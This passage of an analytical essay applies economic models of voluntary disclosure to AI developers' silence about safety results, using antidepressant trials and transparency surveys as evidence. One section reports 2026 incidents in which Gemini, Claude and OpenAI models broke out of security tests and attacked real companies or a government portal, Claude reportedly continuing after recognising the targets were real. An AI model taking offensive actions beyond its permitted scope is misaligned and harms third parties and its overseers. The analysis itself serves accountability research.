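If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average below T is T/2, so T = 2c. The bottom fifth of firms stay silent at a cost of 0.1, the bottom two fifths at 0.2, and all firms at 0.5.

In the five-grade example, suppose publishing is as bad for a developer as being rated 1.2 grades lower. At first everyone is silent, and readers assume a grade of 3. A developer with a 5 gets the equivalent of 3.8 by publishing, so it publishes. The average of the silent developers falls to 2.5, and a developer with a 4 gets 2.8 by publishing, so it publishes too. The average then falls to 2. A developer with a 3 would get only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent even though readers now underrate it. Silence therefore shows that a result was middling or poor, but not necessarily the worst.

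The outcome also depends on what readers expect. If they expect developers with a 3 to publish, they assume silent developers have an average grade of 1.5. A developer with a 3 then does better by publishing, since 1.8 is more than 1.5. Both patterns are stable under the same costs and results. Smith proves that when the cost model has two such outcomes, firms do at least as well in the one with less disclosure. AI developers may therefore have a shared interest in letting a habit of publication lapse. Readers can't tell what silence means from a developer's incentives alone. They also need to know what comparable developers usually publish.

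Smith cites evidence that such costs affect what real companies say. Firms often redact information from contracts they must file with the American securities regulator. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, locations and times, and attributed this to managers not wanting to reveal commercially valuable information.

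### When the developer may have nothing to publish

Companies also hold back information that would be of no use to a competitor. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers are reluctant to release information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. He argues that investors don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extend his model.

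For an AI developer, having no information can mean that it never ran the test. Suppose that a developer ran the test with probability q, and that the results are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A developer that has a result publishes it only if it is above some threshold t. Two groups are then silent:

- developers that didn't run the test, which make up a share 1 − q of all developers and would have scored 1/2 on average
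- developers that ran it and got a result below t, which make up a share qt and scored t/2 on average

The average quality of a silent developer is therefore:

[(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

A developer whose result is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so t must equal this average. Rearranging gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is:

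t = √(1 − q) / [1 + √(1 − q)]

The general condition in *Module 4*, a Duke University lecture (Jiang, 2025), gives the same answer and also applies to other distributions of quality. The table shows the results for three values of q.

| Probability that the developer ran the test | It publishes results above | Silent developers that never ran the test | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
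|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, a silent developer becomes more likely to have had a poor result and less likely to have skipped the test. In the second row, silence raises the probability that a developer skipped the test from 10% to 32%, a likelihood ratio of about 4.2. But a silent developer is still about twice as likely to have run the test and disliked the result as to have skipped it. A critic who believes all the large developers run their tests should therefore suspect a silent one of hiding a poor result.

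Jiang calls the leniency investors show in this model a "benefit of doubt". A developer loses this benefit when outsiders can tell that the developer has a result.

*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) models the sale of a firm by auction, in which investors have some chance of learning whether the firm has received any information. The greater that chance, the lower the threshold above which the firm discloses. For AI, an outside evaluator could have the same effect by announcing that it had tested a model, even without publishing its findings.

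Silence can also become harder to excuse as time passes. Jiang infers from the model that firms are more likely to disclose bad news as an earnings announcement approaches, because by then investors expect managers to have the figures. Similarly, a developer can plausibly say on release day that a long evaluation is unfinished, but that explanation is less convincing six months later.

Jung and Kwon point out that a later disclosure can reveal that an earlier silence was deliberate. If investors learn bad news from another source, managers who have been silent may publish information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. Suppose half of developers run a test, as in the first row of the table, and one gets a result of 0.3. It stays silent because the threshold is 0.41. Outside researchers then show that the model can't score above 0.5, which halves the threshold to about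 0.21, and the developer publishes. If the test predates the researchers' work, readers learn that the developer had already run the test and withheld the result.

The model assumes that developers have information by chance, but they actually choose whether to run a test. A developer that expects a poor result may choose not to test, so untested AI models may be worse than average. A duty to publish can also weaken the incentive to test. In the first row of the table, readers rate an untested model at 0.41. A developer that tests can publish a good result and hide a poor one, so its expected rating is about 0.59. If the law required every developer with a result to publish it, silence would show only that a developer hadn't tested, and readers would rate its model at the average of 0.5. Testing would also bring an average rating of 0.5, so the developer would gain nothing from testing. A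 law that requires publication therefore needs to require the test as well.

### How readers respond to silence

All these models assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game much like the five-grade example. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or show nothing, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. If unravelling were complete, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw nothing.

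Senders showed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the numbers they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. The researchers also asked players what they believed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. They seem to have hidden low numbers because they correctly judged that this would benefit them. Receivers' guesses were also closely related to their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than guessing carelessly.

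A little trust is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose receivers guess 2.3 whenever they see nothing. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by staying silent, and the others by showing their numbers. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so receivers overestimate them by 0.8, even though disclosure is free and everyone knows the sender has a number.

Receivers can learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly get feedback on what senders withheld. Readers of system cards seldom get such feedback. Whether they give a developer the benefit of the doubt over a missing biological risk assessment or assume the worst, they may never find out if they were right.

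Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that silence can be profitable. Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until it opens, and such films tend to be worse than average. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. They found that withheld films earned more at the domestic box office than similar films that critics had seen in advance, and concluded that some filmgoers don't infer low quality from the lack of reviews. However, the studios chose which films to withhold and may have picked those whose audiences mostly ignore critics, so the withholding may not have caused the whole difference.

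Alan Mathios (2000) found a similar pattern in American salad dressings. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s, all the low-fat dressings he studied had them, while most of the fattier ones did not. The unravelling argument predicts roughly this behaviour for the best products. But after labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that some shoppers hadn't worked out what the missing labels meant.

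Readers can also be too suspicious, because parties with good news sometimes keep quiet about it. Harbaugh and To (2005) consider an audience with some information of its own about the sender. Among senders with a given piece of good news, the worst have the most to gain by announcing it, so an announcement can make a sender look bad. Senders with a high reputation may therefore say nothing, especially if mediocre ones could report the same news. The study tests this idea on academics' use of "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and on course syllabuses. A well-regarded AI developer might likewise see no need to announce that a small translation model can't help anyone build a weapon. Harbaugh and To suggest having a third party disclose the news or requiring the sender to do so, either of which would spare the sender from looking too eager.

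### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers have much the same incentive as sellers of apples to publish good results and hold back poor ones, but the assumption that readers can check the claims does not hold for AI. Grossman contrasts a doctor's medical school and class standing, which a patient can verify, with the claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A system card's statement that a model gives "no meaningful help" with biological weapons is closer to the second claim. If a developer could make that statement without running a test and never be found out, readers would learn little from its presence or absence. Penalties for false statements, such as those in SB 53, and access for outside evaluators make both more informative.

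Milgrom notes that his result also requires buyers to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can't verify that for a system card. They can see that a section is missing, but if a developer ran twelve tests and reported nine, they may not be able to tell from the card that the other three exist.

The models also assume that everyone agrees on which results are good. A high score on a test of hacking ability may attract customers and investors but alarm regulators. A developer might therefore omit a high score to avoid scrutiny or a low one to avoid looking weak, so a reader who assumes every missing score was dangerously high will sometimes be wrong.

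Disclosure can harm AI developers, depending on what they would have to reveal. Smith explains that a firm has reason to withhold good news if it would encourage competitors to produce more, but not if it would discourage them. Details of how a developer made its model safer could help rivals, and a description of how testers got past its safeguards could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers tends to be greater when the test result is worse, so even a conscientious developer may say least about its most serious findings. But a determination can take one sentence and reveal very little, so the risk of harm explains missing details better than it explains a missing determination.

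Smith suggests that costs are the more likely explanation for silence when a firm clearly has the information, and that Dye's model may fit better when outsiders can't tell whether it does. A developer almost certainly has scores from the standard automated tests it runs on every model. It is less certain to have results from a long laboratory study with human participants, so if it doesn't mention such a study, there is a greater chance that the study never took place.

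Smith cites research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who found that voluntary disclosure models can't account for how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue them for staying quiet. If an AI developer has repeatedly published unflattering results, a gap in its latest system card is less likely to conceal another unflattering result.

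A legal duty to disclose changes these calculations, but firms may still choose to stay silent. Dye (2013) models firms that must disclose important information but still weigh the costs and benefits of obeying. Their disclosures depend on factors such as the size of the damages and the chance that someone will eventually detect an omission. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A developer that considered only the fine might accept it to keep a damaging result private, but a lawsuit by the Attorney General could also reduce customers' trust and make the result public anyway.

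## Silence that was later checked against the facts

The disclosure models predict that companies tend to hide poor results. If they do, the hidden results should look worse than the published ones, but checking this requires access to the hidden results. In medicine, a regulator keeps many of them on file, and researchers have used those files to measure how much can be inferred when a result goes unpublished. Outsiders have no such archive for AI, but several incidents that came to light in 2026 after weeks or months of silence show roughly what developers knew and when.

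### Antidepressant trials

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to market a drug. They must name each trial's main outcome in advance and later submit the results on that outcome, along with raw data that the agency's statisticians reanalyse. The FDA therefore holds results that never appeared in a journal.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used these files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. They searched journal databases, reference lists and a register of trials. If they found nothing, they contacted the company by telephone or e-mail, and then sent a certified letter with a deadline for replying. They counted a trial as unpublished only when all these steps had failed.

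| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Companies left 61% of the negative or questionable trials unpublished (22 of 36), compared with 2.6% of the positive ones (1 of 38), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 23. "Questionable" trials include those that found no significant benefit on the main outcome but did on several lesser outcomes. A reader who knew only the totals would have put the chance that a given trial was not positive at 49%, and should have raised it to 96% on learning that the trial was unpublished.

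The ratio of 23 is much stronger evidence than the ratio of 6 in the invented system card example, but it measures only how well silence separates bad results from good ones. All 74 trials had taken place, and the FDA knew about all of them, so the ratio can't show how well silence separates companies that did the work from companies that skipped it. For AI developers, it supports the suspicion that a missing test result was unflattering, but not the claim that the test never took place.

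The ratio is also less precise than it looks, because it rests on a single unpublished positive trial. With two, it would have been about 12. Turner and colleagues also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted as unpublished a few trials whose results had appeared in some form. They couldn't tell why results were missing, either. Companies and researchers may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them. An AI developer has less of an excuse, since it can publish its own system card without an editor's approval.

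The unpublished results were usually weak rather than disastrous. The researchers expressed each trial's result as an effect size, a standardised measure of how much better patients did on the drug than on a placebo, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.37 for published trials and 0.15 for unpublished ones. Each of the 12 drugs still beat the placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, but the drugs seemed about a third more effective in the journals than they were. A reader who assumed that every unpublished trial showed a useless drug would have been too pessimistic, though less wrong than one who ignored the unpublished trials.

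### Publications that hid the result

Eleven of the 36 negative or questionable trials were published in journal articles that made them look positive. Nine of these articles omitted the disappointing result on the planned main outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result on another outcome. Twice as many of the 36 trials were not published at all.

Of the 48 articles that reported a positive result, 11 (23%) described a trial that the FDA had not judged positive. Before seeing an article, a reader should have put the chance that the FDA had not judged a trial positive at 49%. A positive article should have lowered that to 23%, which is useful but well short of proof. Someone who checks only whether a system card contains a section on biological risk would accept the equivalent of all 11 articles. A better check is to compare the section with what the developer said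 in advance that it would measure, as the FDA's files allowed the researchers to do for the trials.

Hiding results in this way is still possible in newer trials, although it seems to have become less common. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had published all 15 positive trials accurately. Of the 15 others, seven were published accurately, six were not published, and two appeared only in a combined article that presented a positive result. The share of non-positive trials published accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. The researchers thought that new rules on registering trials and reporting results had played a major part, but acknowledged that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement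 even without them.

Silence became rarer but remained a bad sign. Every positive trial in the newer group was published, so the likelihood ratio has no finite value. Adding half a trial to each cell of the table, a common adjustment for zero counts, gives a ratio of 13. But five of the six unpublished trials concerned a single drug, vilazodone, and may reflect one company's decision about what to publish. In that case, the six trials are closer to two observations.

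A larger collection gives much the same picture. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 trials of depression treatments, including the 74 from the 2008 study. One of 53 positive trials was unpublished, compared with 27 of 52 others, which gives a ratio of about 28. Ten of the 25 non-positive trials that did reach a journal had turned positive on the way. Five more had abstracts that claimed the treatment worked, although the articles themselves did not change the result. (These counts do not quite match the sum of the two earlier studies, which evidently classified a few trials differently.)

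### When the law requires results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires results from many clinical trials to be posted on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. According to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an online tracker run from Oxford University, the law effectively came into force for trials with results due after January 2018.

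The FDA said in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to be required to post results had posted none. On 30 March it had sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

This rate is almost the same as the 31% of antidepressant trials that went unpublished, but the silence may not mean the same thing. Some recipients had submitted results that had not yet passed the website's quality control, and others were late. The Bennett Institute's tracker lists "overdue" trials separately from those "reported (late)", because a trial can move from one group to the other. A count of missing results on any one day therefore includes some that will arrive soon and some that will never appear. The FDA says that companies often fail to disclose negative results, but its figure does not compare reporting rates for trials with good and bad results, so nobody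 can calculate a likelihood ratio from it.

TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes Acceleron Pharma, which in 2021 received the first notice of noncompliance the FDA ever issued under the law. Acceleron had not posted the results of a trial of an abandoned cancer drug, though they had been available in a paywalled journal since 2019. Ocugen received a notice in 2022 about a dry-eye treatment trial that had missed its main goals. Both companies had broken the same rule, but only Ocugen's missing website results hid a failure that readers could not easily have found in a journal. Both companies posted their results after the FDA intervened.

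Companies also do not always leave out results. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) covers drugs that the FDA approved with further studies either required or promised. Companies completed those studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results. The studies were tied to particular approved drugs, which may have helped the agency notice a missing study.

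FDAAA allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, but as of April 2026 the FDA had not collected any, according to TechTarget. Enforcement usually begins with a private warning called a pre-notice. The FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 of these since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices shows no fine against any of the eight. In October 2026 the agency sent two more notices, to Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (2026). When campaigners petitioned for more enforcement, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to start imposing fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

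With so little enforcement, a company's clean record is almost no evidence that it complied. Companies that obeyed the law have not been fined, and nearly all of those that broke it haven't been either, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Similarly, under SB 53, if California's Attorney General has not sued a developer over a missing report, that doesn't show that the report wasn't required.

### AI incidents that became public after a delay

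Drug companies know the results of their trials, but an AI developer may not learn for months that its model did something dangerous in a test, and it cannot disclose the behavior until then. Three incidents from 2026 show that much of a developer's silence can be due to ignorance.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies | May | Late July | The public on 18 September; the companies and authorities at unstated times |
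| Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations | From April | By 27 July | The organisations from 27 July; the public on 30 July |
| OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | The Australian government in September |

The Google and Anthropic incidents involved Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company that tests models for leading developers. Irregular had built tests around a fictional company. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) explains that the fictional company's name happened to match a real internet domain, and that some of the test environments had internet access by mistake. Models meant to attack a simulation could therefore reach real targets. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some models took offensive action in the real world.

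#### Anthropic

Anthropic was silent mostly because it didn't know about the incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. According to Mercer's *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (2026), Anthropic suspended its evaluations two days later, began reviewing past ones, and started contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. It published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that, by Anthropic's account, neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection until additional monitoring revealed it.

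Going by these dates, Anthropic didn't know about the breaches for about three months, then published within about a week at most of discovering them. If it had published a system card in June that didn't mention the breaches, the omission would have been honest. But Anthropic found the incidents by reading transcripts of its own evaluations. A developer can remain ignorant by not looking at records it already has, so one that didn't know about a breach may still have been careless, even if it concealed nothing.

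#### Google

Google was silent for longer after it knew. Its test took place in May, and it did not know about the incidents for about two months. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of July. This fits the statement in The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* that Google detected the incidents in July and opened an investigation. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, about seven weeks after it learned of them and only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

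Google may have met any duty to report while saying nothing in public. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the company had made sure that the three affected businesses knew. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that a spokesperson said Google had also notified authorities, but does not specify which ones or when.

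Google said it didn't need to disclose the incidents because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model. If so, Google had better news to report than some of its rivals. Claude had reportedly carried on after recognising that it had reached real companies, and Anthropic disclosed that anyway. In the simplest disclosure models, a company with relatively good news announces it. Google's silence fits better with models in which disclosure itself can harm a company, since a headline about hacking three companies might do damage even if the safety mechanisms had worked. On Google's account, anyone who took its silence to mean that Gemini had behaved worse than Claude would have been wrong.

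#### OpenAI and Medicare

OpenAI's case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the reported dates, the access occurred in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the Australian government in September. Because these dates give only the month, OpenAI could have taken anywhere from a day or two to nearly two months to tell the government after learning of the access. A company may reasonably need several days to work out what a model did, but it would have trouble justifying several weeks when the affected government could be protecting its systems.

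#### Whether they had a duty to tell anyone

None of these delays clearly broke SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Under the statute, these include a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in during a badly configured test can be alarming without meeting that definition, and Google said its incidents caused no damage.

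SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice require developers to report certain incidents to officials, but not to announce them publicly. Other laws, such as those on computer intrusion and personal data, might have applied depending on what the models reached, and Australian law could have required OpenAI to notify someone about the portal. SB 53's reporting deadline is counted from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that reviews its transcripts slowly also postpones its deadline.

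### Silence about incidents nobody knew to expect

The antidepressant ratio of 23 doesn't apply to these incidents. A completed trial has a result, so readers can expect a publication, but a developer whose models have never broken into anything has no incident to announce and normally says nothing.

Before September, Google's silence was slight evidence that its models had not been involved. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed incidents involving Irregular's tests. Of the four developers now known to have been affected, only Google had stayed silent until the press reported it. Suppose one in four affected developers stays silent and every unaffected developer does. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, so silence lowers a 50% probability that a developer was affected to 20%. A reader who reasoned this way in August would have made a sound inference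 but wrongly concluded that Google was probably unaffected.

The true share of affected developers that stay silent is probably higher than one in four, because the count leaves out any that are still silent. But even if every affected developer stayed silent, the ratio could only rise to 1. Silence about incidents can become suspicious only if unaffected developers start saying that they are unaffected. In its July post, Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. If most had done so and published the results, even when they found nothing, a developer that published no review would have stood out.

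A direct question can also change what silence means. On 7 August Mercer reported that Irregular would not reveal whether more developers had been affected. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Irregular later said that it had notified the relevant developers in late July, and OpenAI dates its own notice to 29 July. Irregular therefore seems to have known about Google when it declined to answer. Another developer had in fact been affected, but a firm that tests products in confidence has reason to refuse such questions whatever the answer is. If it said "no" whenever that was true, each refusal would reveal that a client had been affected.

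The number of incidents is disputed. The Record reported that Irregular argued the disclosed cases had one underlying cause and were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward, a critic, replied that a shared cause does not make several events one incident. Because the cause was shared, the four affected developers are weak evidence of how often AI tests go wrong in general. But each developer decided for itself when to tell the public, so the incidents provide four separate observations of how developers handle bad news.

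### Which silences get checked

People rarely choose at random which silences to investigate. The Wall Street Journal reported on Google after three other developers had disclosed similar incidents, and Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure. Investigations that find nothing also seldom make the news. Anyone judging from cases like these would therefore overestimate how often silence hides a problem.

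The silences that journalists check can make concealment look much more common than it is. If 10 of 100 silences hide a problem, tips from employees and victims might lead journalists to check eight of those 10, along with nine of the 90 harmless ones. Eight of the 17 checked silences (47%) would then hide a problem, although the true rate is 10%. The public record can also understate the number of concealed problems, because in this example the journalists miss two.

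The antidepressant studies largely avoid this difficulty because the FDA's files listed the trials whether or not anyone suspected a company of hiding them. But the studies covered only approved drugs, so they can't show how companies treat the results of drugs that failed. The EU's AI Office is best placed to do the same for AI. It could compare each full Model Report with the summary the company publishes, although outsiders could not repeat the comparison. California's annual incident reports will help less because the incidents are anonymised, so readers won't be able to match one to a company that said nothing about it.

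## How often AI developers leave safety information out

Journalists choose which silences to investigate, so their cases can't show how common omissions are. Measuring that requires a survey that checks many developers or releases for the same items, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Researchers published several such surveys in 2025 and 2026. Scorecards check whether developers had promised to disclose something, but most of these surveys only count what was disclosed. The omission rates are high but depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

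### Releases by Chinese developers

The largest count comes from a review that SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published in October 2026. According to The Indian Express, the review covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had a result available by launch.

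SemiAnalysis counted a result as a disclosure only if it was specific and concerned a named model. The result could cover harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. General claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe did not count. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but readers can't match that statement to a result for any particular model.

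The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases and found results for 31. News coverage of the review does not explain the other 13, which may have included some safety information that fell short of the definition. Counting all 13 as disclosures would raise the rate only to 5.1%.

The choice of what to count as a release matters more. Arab 48 reports that SemiAnalysis counted 116 research models as well as 741 product models, and did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that published a thorough report on its flagship and then released nine smaller versions without separate reports would therefore have a disclosure rate of 10%. Companies also differ in how they name and divide their models, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the rates to rank them on safety. A count of flagships alone might have produced a higher rate, but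 SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% figure can't show how much more or less Chinese developers disclose than American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major models, but a fair comparison would also have to include their minor versions and research models.

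The review also cannot show how many models the companies tested. Baptista explains in a Reuters story, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, that it measured public disclosure and that the companies may have tested their models privately. They may also have had no legal duty to publish. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern AI applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

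### What one more silent release is worth

Suppose the nine companies tested every model and published results for 3.6% of them. A tested model would then lack a published result 96.4% of the time, and an untested model would always lack one, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.964, or about 1.04. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that a company had skipped its tests on a new model should raise that to only 20.6% on finding no published result.

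If the companies instead tested only 43 of the 857 models and published results for 31, a tested model would lack a published result 28% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be about 3.6. But the reader should already have put the chance that any given model was untested at 95%, and silence would raise this only to 98.5%. Under either assumption, silence barely changes the reader's view of a particular model. A published result is much more informative because, unless it is false, it shows that the test took place.

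The review also provides rare data on late publication. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared after the model's launch. On their launch days, 848 models had no result, and only 2.6% of those had gained one by the time of the review, though some recent models may still gain one. Similar gaps between launch and publication led to complaints about Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok in 2025, and California's SB 53 now requires a report by the time of deployment.

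### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

University researchers have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The index checks for 100 kinds of information from a small number of companies, whereas SemiAnalysis looked for one kind in many releases. The current edition has 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects.

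A company earns a point for each indicator it satisfies. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. One requires the developer to have evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at the time of release, so a late report should not earn the point. Others cover risk thresholds, outside evaluators and incidents of misuse.

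Companies can miss points on the index for incomplete answers, so treating every missing point as silence would overstate how often they say nothing. In the Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the graders comment that DeepSeek explained how it acquired data for one model but didn't make clear which data came from its own web crawling and which from existing public datasets.

For the first edition, the researchers scored ten companies on public information they had compiled, then sent the companies their scores for rebuttal before publication. Since 2024 they have also asked companies to submit their own reports and have discussed the disclosures with them. A company can therefore point out a document the graders overlooked or publish something new, which makes it less likely that it misses a point because of a poor search.

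*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a conspicuously low score but have little incentive to be much more open than that requires. This resembles the disclosure models in which a company publishes only as much as readers expect.

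Most companies published some information about their risk evaluations but gave limited detail on how they ran them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities.

The fall in the average since 2024 may overstate how much companies' behaviour changed, because the researchers made many indicators more specific. In earlier editions, for example, they asked developers to describe their models' capabilities, while in 2025 they asked which capabilities developers had specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore lose points despite publishing the same information in both years. The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI assessed for the first time.

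Scores also depend on whether companies prepare their own reports. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition submitted one. In 2025 the researchers gathered the information themselves, with help from AI agents, for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by five, and some of that may reflect the missing reports rather than new secrecy. But missing reports don't explain Meta's 29-point drop, because Meta was not among the six.

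### What companies disclosed when asked

The 2024 edition gives the best evidence of what ordinary silence means. It used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition, but the researchers asked companies for reports instead of relying only on what was already public. Wan and colleagues report that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company that had also taken part in 2023 disclosed something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, the new information accounted for roughly half their points.

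If each new disclosure earned a point, the average company would have scored roughly 41 out of 100 without them. Asking companies for a report therefore recovered about 17 of the 59 missing points, or roughly 28%. In those cases the company was able to answer, and any objection it had to publishing was weak enough for a request to overcome. It may never have thought of publishing the information, or may have thought nobody wanted it.

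But the new information was mostly about routine matters: the human labour behind training data, the computing power used for training, and policies on how people may use the models. Several companies clarified that they had used no human labour, so they had not been hiding anything by leaving it out earlier. A company has more to lose by publishing a bad result on a biological weapons test, and may be less willing to do so on request. All 14 companies had also agreed to submit reports, so they were probably more open than those that hadn't.

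The finding still supports the advice to ask before accusing. A critic who treated every gap in the 2023 index as a deliberate refusal would have turned out to be wrong about many of them within months.

### AI agents

Requests for information had less effect on the developers of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and companies offered substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Because so few companies replied, a reader can infer very little from one company's failure to reply.

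The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of which concerned safety. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8%). The developers were therefore generally willing to describe their products at length, but they said much less about safety.

Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. According to the index's *Further Details* page, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

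The researchers recorded "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. Anyone reusing the data should keep the two labels separate, because merging them would present an unsuccessful search as a finding about the company's conduct. The researchers also found a safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, but noted that the companies might have practices they had not documented publicly.

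Many agents run on a model that another company built, usually one from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer and colleagues recorded only information specific to the agent, so an agent with no safety results might run on a model with a long system card. They argue that testing the model isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and policies, but the agent's developer may have assumed that it was. An empty entry could mean that nobody tested the agent, or that the two companies each thought testing was the other's job.

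HubSpot, which makes business software, says that an outside firm tested the security of its Breeze agents by trying to break into them, but it publishes neither the methods nor the findings. This gives readers some reason to believe that the test took place, but they can't tell how the agents performed.

### How much each omission can show

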